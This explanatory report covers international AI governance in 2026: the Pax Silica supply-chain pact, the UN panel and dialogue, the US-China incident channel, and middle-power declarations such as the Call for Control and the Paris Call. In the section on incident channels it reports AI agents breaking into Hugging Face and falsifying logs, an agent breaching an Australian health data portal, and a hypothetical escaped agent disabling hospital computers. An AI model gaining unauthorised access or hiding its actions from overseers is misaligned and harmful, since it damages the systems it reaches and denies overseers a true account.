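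The signatories undertook to protect the technologies that AI supply chains depend on, including software, materials, components and knowledge. They also undertook to protect critical infrastructure such as ports, energy systems and computer networks. Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, reports that a technology counts as sensitive if "hostile actors" could gain a meaningful military or intelligence advantage from it, or undue economic leverage over the signatories. The declaration does not name China. The State Department's release, printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), lists five proposed working groups:

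- policies that favour innovation;
- the adoption of AI in key sectors;
- cooperation along the supply chain;
- safe harbors and supply-chain security hubs;
- the security and resilience of AI.

The declaration is mainly about economic security. It deals with who can obtain AI technology and who can interrupt its supply, whereas an AI safety agreement would deal with what the systems might do and how to test or restrain them. Model testing is not the stated subject of any of the five proposed groups, though the group on security and resilience could come to include it. The two kinds of agreement overlap somewhat because measures against the theft of software and know-how may also protect a dangerous model's weights.

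China's foreign ministry responded the next day. Its spokesperson Mao Ning said AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groups, the American broadcaster VOA reported. When the coalition began, the State Department had said it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies" on suppliers and did not mean to isolate any one country.

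The objection matters for AI safety because the two groups share members. Six of the ten signatories (Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) also belong to the Network. A News, citing the Financial Times, reported that an American official expected the European Commission, which houses the EU AI Office, to sign a week later. Nothing suggests that the Network has taken on Pax Silica's aims. But officials in Beijing could reasonably doubt that a testing group is purely technical when most of its members have also signed a pact that seems to have been written with China in mind.

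Other events of 2026 fit the same pattern. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China leads. In August, reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry about a letter that the United States reportedly planned to send to countries that had signed an American statement on AI. According to *China says nations free to choose AI models* (Sajid, 2026), the letter would warn them against joining initiatives with requirements that the United States considered incompatible with its own. The ministry replied that China opposed "forcing countries to take sides".

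China is an interested party too. It criticised exclusive groupings four months after founding an organisation of its own, and it is offering developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). Xinhua's *中方代表在联合国人工智能治理全球对话首次会议上发言* (2026) reports that China's representative at the Geneva Dialogue called for the UN to be the main channel and said that every country had the right to choose its own AI products. That right is a principle of sovereignty, but it also serves China's interest in selling its AI products.

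In late November 2026, countries could still work with both camps. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an opinion article in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, counts 26 signatories of Pax Silica and 37 members of WAICO, with Kazakhstan in both. Days after signing the San Francisco Declaration, Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance. The declaration is not binding, so signatories can deal with both sides without breaching it. The bloc objection describes a real risk, but so far middle-sized states have mostly avoided choosing a side.

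### General texts and missing states

Critics of the universal approach say that open forums attract members by requiring little of them and still lose the states that matter most. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, came close to conceding the first point in July 2026, when Stokel-Walker quoted her as saying that agreement among 193 member states was "almost impossible".

The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 is the clearest example of the second point. It was a summit of invited governments rather than a UN meeting, but its organisers aimed for broad participation. Its declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI had 61 signatories, about twice as many as the Bletchley Declaration. The United States and the United Kingdom had both signed at Bletchley but refused to sign in Paris. Both later signed the narrower San Francisco Declaration.

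The US government stated its opposition to global AI governance more explicitly in 2026. At the New Delhi summit in February, White House adviser Michael Kratsios said "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. A day earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had told the summit that "a handful of countries" could not decide the future of AI. In June, an American official repeated the rejection at a Pax Silica summit in Washington and presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He urged governments to see AI mainly as a source of growth.

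The United States also turned against the UN panel. *Why the US shows little interest in global AI governance*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, reports that the US was one of only two countries to vote against the panel in February 2026, and that its representatives said they would work with "like-minded nations" instead. The article calls this a vote to establish the panel, but the Assembly had already established it in August 2025, so the vote was presumably on appointing the 40 members.

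The Assembly could appoint the panel without American support because it did not need a unanimous vote, and two American scientists sit on the panel. But the panel cannot make American companies or their government share anything. Rules that covered every country except the United States would have applied to the developers of only 48 of the 107 notable models of 2025. By this measure, the absence of the United States from a universal agreement would leave a larger gap than China's absence from the Network.

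### Whether breadth brings acceptance later

Supporters reply that early texts have to be general because their purpose is to bring states into a process. The Global Digital Compact only promised the panel and the Dialogue, but within two years both had produced results. According to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, the panel's co-chairs call their report a common baseline for governments everywhere. A government that has used the panel's terms for several years, and has seen scientists from its own region among the authors, will find it harder to dismiss a later rule as foreign. It may also have trained the people needed to apply that rule.

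*Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) offers some evidence that broad bodies can converge without a treaty. It analyses 327 policy documents from the African Union, the G20 and the Asia-Pacific groups APEC and ASEAN, and finds that all four prioritise the same ten themes but use different means. To address bias in AI systems, for instance, APEC favours supervised trials of new rules, while the African Union favours data that represent African populations. The paper concludes that rules can work together without being identical. If so, a universal forum could agree on aims and leave the methods to regions.

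However, the study measures only what these bodies wrote, and governments often endorse themes they do little about. The ten themes include the digital economy, education, gender equality and climate policy, but not the testing of models for dangerous abilities. The convergence therefore doesn't show that a broad forum could agree on the matters that most concern the institutes.

The history of the Pugwash Conferences, at which scientists from rival countries discussed nuclear weapons during the Cold War, only partly supports the reply. New America's *To Ensure a Responsible AI Future, We Need Global Cooperation* (2024) takes the conferences as a loose model in arguing for wider dialogues alongside the Network. The meetings now involve hundreds of experts worldwide, but the first, in 1957, was about as small as the Network, with 22 scientists from ten countries.

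So far, each step in the UN process has committed governments to little more than the next step. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress to back up multilateral commitments. The 2027 consultations will be the first real test of how governments respond. If they agree on common understandings that would cost some of them money or restrict their companies, this slow process will have started to work. It will still need the support of the United States, whose opposition has grown since the General Assembly created the panel without a vote.

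## The view that the United States and China must settle the main questions between themselves

The US government rejects global governance of AI but negotiates with China about AI risks. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), President Trump returned from a November 2026 meeting with Xi Jinping promising "some joint guardrails, the two of us". Supporters of a two-power approach think an agreement between the two countries should come first. The two build most of the advanced models, so a pact between them would cover most of the danger, and no wider pact could work if either stayed out.

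### How much two countries could cover

A pact binding American and Chinese developers would have covered 88% of the notable AI models of 2025, by the UN panel's count, compared with 12% for a pact among the other 191 UN members. The two countries' share of frontier models, a narrower category, may well be higher.

The case also rests on competition. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report a common argument that rivalry between states could lead them to neglect safety. If the United States delays a model for more tests, China may catch up, and China faces the same risk if it delays. A promise of caution from its rival changes either government's calculation, provided that it can check the promise, but the same promise from Canada or Kenya does not.

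But the share of models does not measure the share of danger, because containment is only as effective as the least careful developer's precautions. One careless developer among those behind the remaining 12% of models could undo the precautions of all the rest.

The number of developers a pact covers also depends on its threshold for regulation. Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would regulate any model whose training takes more than a set amount of computation. The suggested thresholds run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A threshold at the top of that range would cover few developers, probably nearly all of them in the United States and China, while one at the bottom, ten thousand times lower, would cover developers in many more countries.

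Even a high computing threshold does not keep the number of countries involved small for long, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability. If the requirement halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about three years and four months, and developers in more countries could afford one like it. A two-party pact would give the two governments some time, but they would have to use it to bring in others.

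### Why a treaty between two might come sooner

Each extra party to a treaty is another government that may delay it. Suppose that a treaty takes effect only when every party has ratified it. Each government takes two years on average, and one that has already waited a year is no closer to ratifying than one that has just begun. The average wait for *n* parties is then

2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) years.

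Two parties would take an average of 3 years to both ratify, because the first ratifies after one year on average and the other takes two more. Ten parties would take 5.9 years, and all 193 UN members would take 11.7.

Real treaties with many parties usually take effect after a fixed number of ratifications, which shortens the wait. More importantly, the two parties here are rivals. If each needed eight years on average, the pair would take 12 years, slightly longer than the 193 ordinary states would. So the argument holds only if Washington and Beijing want the treaty almost as much as other governments would. A treaty with a single partner also still faces obstacles at home, since the US Senate must approve any formal treaty by a two-thirds vote.

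Scholefield and colleagues recommend a wider treaty that would require audits of models above a compute threshold and let an international network of AI safety institutes pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Most institutes in the present Network have no such power, and China is not a member. Scholefield and colleagues also report the view that checking compliance will probably take international cooperation, because the supply chain for AI hardware is global. Two governments that signed a treaty alone might therefore need chip-producing countries to help them check it.

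They would also have to decide who carries the burden of proof. In one proposal that Scholefield and colleagues discuss, governments would need tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. In another, developers would have to produce evidence that a model is safe. When the evidence is unclear, work continues under the first rule and stops under the second, so a government that thinks it is behind has a reason to prefer the first.

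### Technical work that rivals can share

Rivals have cooperated on dangerous technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to ask what AI researchers could share in the same way. Safety and capability are harder to separate in AI, because some techniques that make a model safer also make it perform better.

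They consider four fears a government might have about joint work: that it could make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose secrets, or give the rival an opening to do damage. On that basis, they judge verification and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations.

Verification means checking a claim someone has already made, such as how much computing power a training run used, so it need not teach a rival anything about building better models. Confirming that a model was trained on a named dataset might reveal nothing new, although finding out which data it was trained on would. The Open Skies Treaty similarly limited what military observation could reveal by letting members fly over one another's territory with only certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

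Cooperating on verification still carries risks. An inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may also see its security systems. A rival that helps write the checking software could hide a back door in it and later fake compliance, though Bucknall and colleagues suggest that developing the software in public and paying people to find flaws would reduce this risk. The larger problem is that the tools are immature. Methods for proving that software meets a specification cannot yet handle language models, and secure ways to verify how computing hardware is used are at an early stage. Rivals could begin this research now, but a treaty that relied on it would have to wait for the results.

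Protocols are written procedures, such as those for protecting a model's weights or reporting an accident. The two governments would mostly be writing down what both already know, and neither would need access to the other's systems. The main risk is political, because states and companies have used standards bodies to promote rules that suit their own industries. A common definition of an AI incident would also count as a protocol, which is encouraging for the prospects of an incident channel.

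Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has so many uses. A computing cluster for safety experiments could also train a harmful model, and a partner could tamper with it. If the cluster builds on national systems, engineers may have to describe those systems to an adversary. Software for organising tests, such as the British institute's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot, exposes far less. Bucknall and colleagues also think a shared cluster is unlikely to give one side a large secret advantage, since each side could more easily detect progress the other made using it.

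Evaluations of dangerous abilities raise most of the four concerns at once. Techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities can strengthen a rival's models. For example, telling models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tasks, and some developers then built the instruction into their systems. A precise test of a dangerous ability also helps anyone trying to develop that ability measure their progress. Joint testing may require privileged access to the model. Two rivals could more safely compare tests for false or biased answers, or study what makes any test reliable.

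These are expert judgements rather than results from trial projects. Bucknall and colleagues did not compare the benefits of the four areas, so the safest area to share work in may not be the one that reduces danger most.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese scientists cooperated on AI safety long before their governments did. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers in the field. The two presidents did not discuss AI until 2023, and their officials met in Geneva for talks on the subject in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

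The governments planned more dialogues after Geneva, but apparently held none during Trump's first 20 months back in office. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the talks planned for September 2026 as the first under his administration. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to them in Beijing in May, and that the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

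On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out export controls on chips and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. Within a week, the two presidents met in Washington and both governments announced an agreement.

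*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes announcements from the White House and China's State Council that are nearly identical in substance. Both governments committed in writing to discuss risks and benefits and to create a bilateral channel for incidents. The White House wrote that the countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", whose next exchange would take place "by November 2026". The State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and put the next exchange "in November 2026". The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese passage uses "AI" throughout.

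Trump and Xi had different hopes for the communication channel. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China's position was the same, while Xi spoke at the White House of keeping AI "always under human control".

On 10 November Bessent told a gala in New York that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight. Comparing procedures for such assessments would be fairly safe by Bucknall and colleagues' criteria, but exchanging the tests themselves would be much more sensitive. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), which covered the same speech, reported that the governments were still only planning to establish the channel.

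The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November have much less in common than the September texts did. Global Times, citing the Xinhua news agency, reported Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. According to the Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on Centrum.cz, the Chinese foreign ministry's report named no specific limits on military systems.

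Bessent said on television the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. He presented this as a major achievement of the trip. But no written statement released after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Beijing has not confirmed the understanding, so the only account of it is American.

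The content of the understanding is also uncertain. A commander might approve a whole operation once or confirm every strike, and either could count as human involvement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. Trump also gave no details of his "joint guardrails".

Since then, neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel is working. It is unclear whether officials held the dialogue session due in November or whether the presidents' conversation replaced it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

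### What an incident channel needs

An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, could escape while an American company is testing it and disable the computers of a hospital in China. The company would have to notice and tell its own government before Washington could warn Beijing. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo therefore puts domestic rules first, requiring large AI companies in both countries to report serious incidents. Such incidents may be hard to notice. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026 and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

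Officials then need a definition to decide whether to pass the report on. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm. An agent that broke into a Chinese database but damaged nothing would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. A low threshold gives earlier warning but more false alarms, which may lead the people on duty to ignore the line.

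Triolo thinks the channel would also need technical staff to answer it, perhaps in existing safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, adds that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach the two leaders. The channel would therefore need at least two levels of contact, with specialists handling most cases and a way to reach the leaders quickly in a few.

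The speed of an international warning depends largely on domestic law, especially the deadline for the company's first report. Suppose the company takes the full 24 hours allowed, officials take 12 hours to decide, and the call takes one. Beijing would learn of the escape after 37 hours. A faster telephone line could save less than an hour, but halving the company's deadline would save 12.

The governments must also protect what they disclose. A useful warning about the escaped agent might have to identify the software flaw the agent exploited, and the recipient could use that flaw for an attack of its own. The two sides would have to agree on who may see a warning and what they may do with it. A government may also stay silent if it expects the other to treat a report as an admission of guilt. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

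So far, the two governments have publicly agreed only that a channel should exist. Neither has published a definition, contact points, deadlines or rules on disclosure, though they may have settled some of these in private.

### Chips, trade and the hotline precedent

Disputes over technology and trade could interrupt the talks before officials fill in these details. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The rule took effect on the day the presidents met, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

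The meeting still went ahead, which is some evidence that talks on AI can continue during a dispute over chips. But NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* attributes the calm largely to the two leaders' personal rapport. Calm that depends on their relationship may not last after they leave office.

Chips are also harder to separate from safety than the September agenda implied. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Beijing could therefore suspect that any American safety proposal is meant to preserve that lead. A treaty based on computing thresholds would worsen that suspicion, because American inspectors would be counting chips in China while their government tried to limit how many China could obtain. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted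 by VOA, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

Defenders of two-power talks answer that rivals need hotlines because they do not trust each other. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and kept it through decades of arms competition. They did not agree until 1971 to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk starting a war. The line came eight years before a written rule on what to report, so the gaps in the AI channel need not make it useless. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says in its full title that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". A line that officials use for routine matters is more likely to work in an emergency.

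The precedent of the nuclear hotline supports a warning channel more than a treaty, since a hotline does not limit anyone's weapons. The comparison is imperfect because governments controlled the nuclear weapons and could expect to hear of an accident quickly, whereas an AI incident may begin inside a private company that has not noticed it. A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that Beijing had declined a call between the two defence chiefs.

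### The countries outside the talks

Even a perfect communication line between Washington and Beijing might leave a third country uninformed about an incident that harms it. VOA reports that Australia found an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Nothing the two powers have announced would oblige either to warn a third country in that position. Australia can at least turn to its partners in the Network, but most states have no such arrangement.

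The chip dispute also affects third countries. The November rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. Singapore is on the list even though it belongs to both the Network and Pax Silica.

Supporters can fairly reply that every country, including those that had no part in the talks, would gain if the two leading developers made a catastrophe less likely. This argument holds for warnings and basic precautions, but it is weaker if the two governments decide how much risk is acceptable, because each might accept risks to other countries' hospitals and banks in return for a lead over its rival. The two governments could reduce this problem by forwarding warnings to any affected state and publishing their definition of an incident for others to adopt. Meanwhile, several middle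 powers have begun to issue their own declarations.

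## The view that middle powers should form their own coalition

Many countries outside the US-China talks have leading researchers, large markets or companies that the AI industry cannot easily replace. Supporters of a middle-power coalition argue that these states could influence AI developers if they acted together, and that they need not wait for Washington and Beijing, which may take years to agree, if they ever do. In the autumn of 2026, middle powers issued two joint declarations and Canada proposed a new international board.

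### What middle powers could combine

In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, an essay for the University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, Liu (2026) criticises national self-reliance in AI. Governments in South Korea, Britain and the European Union increasingly want to build every layer of the technology at home, from chips to finished models. Liu thinks no country can do this, and that trying may turn ordinary trade links into weapons. Liu proposes that each state develop the part of the supply chain it is good at, and that small groups of states that trust one another combine their parts.

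Such a group could bargain because some parts of the chip supply chain have few substitutes. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print advanced chips, and withholding them could cut a country off from those chips. Liu also notes that Germany and South Korea purify about 69% of the silicon for China, although China is the largest source of the raw material. If the members depend on each other about equally, none can easily coerce the rest.

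But a state that uses such leverage may lose it. Liu notes that when Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by building up its own producers. Liu's example of a balanced supply chain, for the optical parts of AI chips, includes an American company as well as French, Israeli and Swedish ones. The essay is about trade, and it sets out a research programme rather than findings. It doesn't show that a country supplying wafers or lasers could persuade an AI developer to delay a release or open a model to testers.

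Others want middle powers to build their own frontier model. The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) presents a memo co-written by the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, which warns that countries without such models or the hardware to train them must choose between "dependence and weakness". *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, explains that states could save money by splitting the cost of training a model and each running the finished model at home. Training is a large one-time expense, while the cost of running a model rises with each user. If training cost $3 billion, ten states would pay $300 million each.

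The essay's figures make the project look possible but difficult. According to the essay, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That total includes people who grew up in Canada or France and now work in California, so it shows how many researchers a joint project might attract, not how many it already has. American companies control nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power and China has 15%, which leaves roughly 10% for all the middle powers together, including Europe's 5%. That might be enough to train one competitive model if governments pooled it, but leading developers replace their models often, so the partners would have to keep paying for new ones.

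A new frontier developer would also create a safety risk. Containment is only as secure as the least secure developer, so another set of model weights that could be stolen would leave everyone less safe unless the new developer guarded them well. Supporters could answer that a public project would invest more in reliability than a company racing its competitors. The project might also give governments some practical experience of building advanced models, which would help them judge companies' claims.

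A coalition that only wants to influence safety can offer tests, common rules and diplomatic support, which cost much less than building its own model. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that middle powers may already be creating the networks they need to coordinate, and that Britain would strengthen its own position by leading the effort. The comment responds mainly to a joint statement that Britain had not signed.

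### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland and Norway launched that statement on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. News reports counted the signatories differently. The official list, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has 22 names, representing 20 states and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. The Finnish announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also gives the total as 22 leaders from 20 countries.

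The 20 states are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* describes Singapore as the only Asian country involved, but Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates are in Asia too.

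Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the call. Japan and South Korea did not sign either, so only half of the Network's ten members did (Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and, through von der Leyen, the European Union). Chatham House says the signatories are all "arguably" middle powers, though the term hardly fits Iceland, which has about 400,000 people.

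The leaders ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They ask UN members to build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

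These are requests, with no deadline, budget or means of enforcement. The text doesn't say what the thresholds would be or who would measure them. A rule based on computing power can apply as soon as a developer reports the size of a training run, but someone has to test a model to know whether it has crossed a capability threshold. The institution could therefore call states together in time only if testers had already examined the model. The word "mandatory" also has no force until a government passes a law, which any of the 20 could do without waiting for the UN.

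In the Finnish and Norwegian initiative, a small group gives political support to a proposed universal body that every state would help design. Its members do not propose to run the institution or limit who joins, and they left the statement open to other leaders. This differs from the plan in which a few capable states first develop the tests and larger forums adopt them later. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

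The 20 sponsors could try to win a vote in the General Assembly. If all 193 members voted, they would need 77 more votes for a simple majority. But a vote would not give inspectors access to any company's laboratory, and the United States, which has the most laboratories, opposes the project. President Trump told the Assembly the next day that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

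Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The comparison shows how difficult verification would be. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's inspections, whereas the five recognised nuclear powers accept them voluntarily and choose which sites to offer. An AI agency would mostly have to inspect the leading powers, since their companies build the models.

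AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, objects to the signatories' approach. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on undisturbed. He wants the European Union and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against computer attacks, and to hold developers liable. His proposal would be faster for the EU, which has its own AI law, but it gives Kenya or Singapore little to do and depends on an American government that opposes new restrictions.

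The signatories also have little in common politically. According to Chatham House, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told an audience there soon afterwards that like-minded countries should form coalitions around secure, democratic technology. But the Call's signatories include the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy, and Kazakhstan, which belongs to both the American-led Pax Silica and the Chinese-led WAICO. That variety helps in gathering votes at the UN, but it would be a serious obstacle if the same states tried to exchange confidential test results, as Liu's trusted coalitions would require.

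### Canada's technology stability board

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney suggested in mid-September that governments create an AI safety board like the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. Solomon said on 22 September that a "technology stability board" would evaluate models before their release to check that they do what their makers intend (Narcity, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*).

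Carney and Solomon seem to have described two different bodies. One would monitor and recommend, which it could do using public information and what governments choose to tell it. The other would evaluate unreleased models, so it would need companies to hand them over, and specialists and secure computers to test them. This second body would be much more useful for catching a dangerous model, but much harder to set up.

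When Solomon spoke, Canada had not launched or formally announced the board. It had no signatories, budget, deadline or powers, and its likely membership was unclear. Solomon said he had discussed it with his counterparts in the G7, which includes the United States. He had also met ministers on 18 September. Narcity describes them as G20 ministers, a group that would include China. A British and Canadian announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026), instead calls them "like-minded".

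The board might therefore not be a middle-power body. According to Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*, Carney has said that Canada, the United States, China and France must "join forces" on regulation. Karadeglija reports that when Solomon was asked on 23 September whether Canada was leading the international work, he pointed to its domestic legislation and to a $150 million investment in Bengio's research on safer AI. For now, the proposal shows that Canada is interested in such a body, but not that other governments would join or pay for it.

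### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

Seven weeks after the Finnish and Norwegian statement, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, in Paris and online. The meeting on 9 November 2026 ended with a declaration that companies signed alongside governments. Canada's list, relayed in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), names these signatories:

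- six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway;
- ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia;
- four civil society organisations: AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI.

Other accounts give different numbers, partly because they mix attendees with signatories. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which cites the French presidency, the participants included leaders from Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone, the US Treasury secretary and executives from seven companies. None of those four governments is on the Canadian list. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan among the first endorsers, probably for the same reason. Libnanews' *International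 security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to overseeing models.

NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) quotes a post in which Macron claimed to have secured commitments "from everyone". But China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, as the Canadian technology site BetaKit points out.

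The next table compares the signatories of the two declarations with the members of the Network.

| State | Signed the Call for Control | Signed the Paris Call | Member of the Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bahrain, Norway | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finland, the Netherlands | Yes | Yes | Only through the EU |
| Australia, Kenya, Singapore | Yes | No | Yes |
| France | No | Yes | Yes |
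| Japan, South Korea, the UK, the US | No | No | Yes |
| China | No | No | No |

Canada is the only state in all three groups. Only five of the 20 states behind the September statement signed in Paris. Those five were also the only ones of the 20 whose leaders the French presidency listed as attending, so the low number may reflect absence more than refusal. Both texts remain open to new signatories.

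The Paris Call asks more of its signatories than the September statement does. According to ABC Color, governments, developers and researchers committed to creating a common framework for evaluating advanced models, drawing on the Network's work. The evaluations would focus on cyber-attacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and on loss of control. Signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They would also strengthen early warnings of serious incidents and study whether to create a special body for international cooperation.

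Developers promised to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and build in ways to shut them down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, and to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers.

A standard format would make results from different testers easier to compare. But the tests that matter most here concern weapons and cyber-attacks, and their results are the most likely to count as sensitive. The repository would be much less useful if companies could withhold a poor score on those grounds. Testers could limit the problem by publishing the scores and keeping the questions secret.

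The shutdown promise has a gap too, because it cannot cover copies of open-weight models that users have already downloaded. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs have both released such models.

Libnanews reports that the French presidency's communiqué contains no timetable and no sanctions, and press accounts of the declaration mention no budget. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the Centre for Law, Technology and Society at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents but expected them to fail without regulators to follow up, because voluntary standards had failed before. Companies including Google and Meta had already made voluntary safety commitments to governments at the Seoul summit in 2024, although the French presidency presents the latest company commitments as a first of their kind.

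### Depending on models that others build

Middle powers want to set conditions for companies that mostly answer to other governments. Of the ten companies that signed in Paris, only Cohere and Mistral AI are based in a country that also signed. Four of the others are American, and the remaining four are based in Germany, Italy, Japan and Britain. If OpenAI broke its promise to admit independent testers, none of the six governments that signed could act against it as its home regulator.

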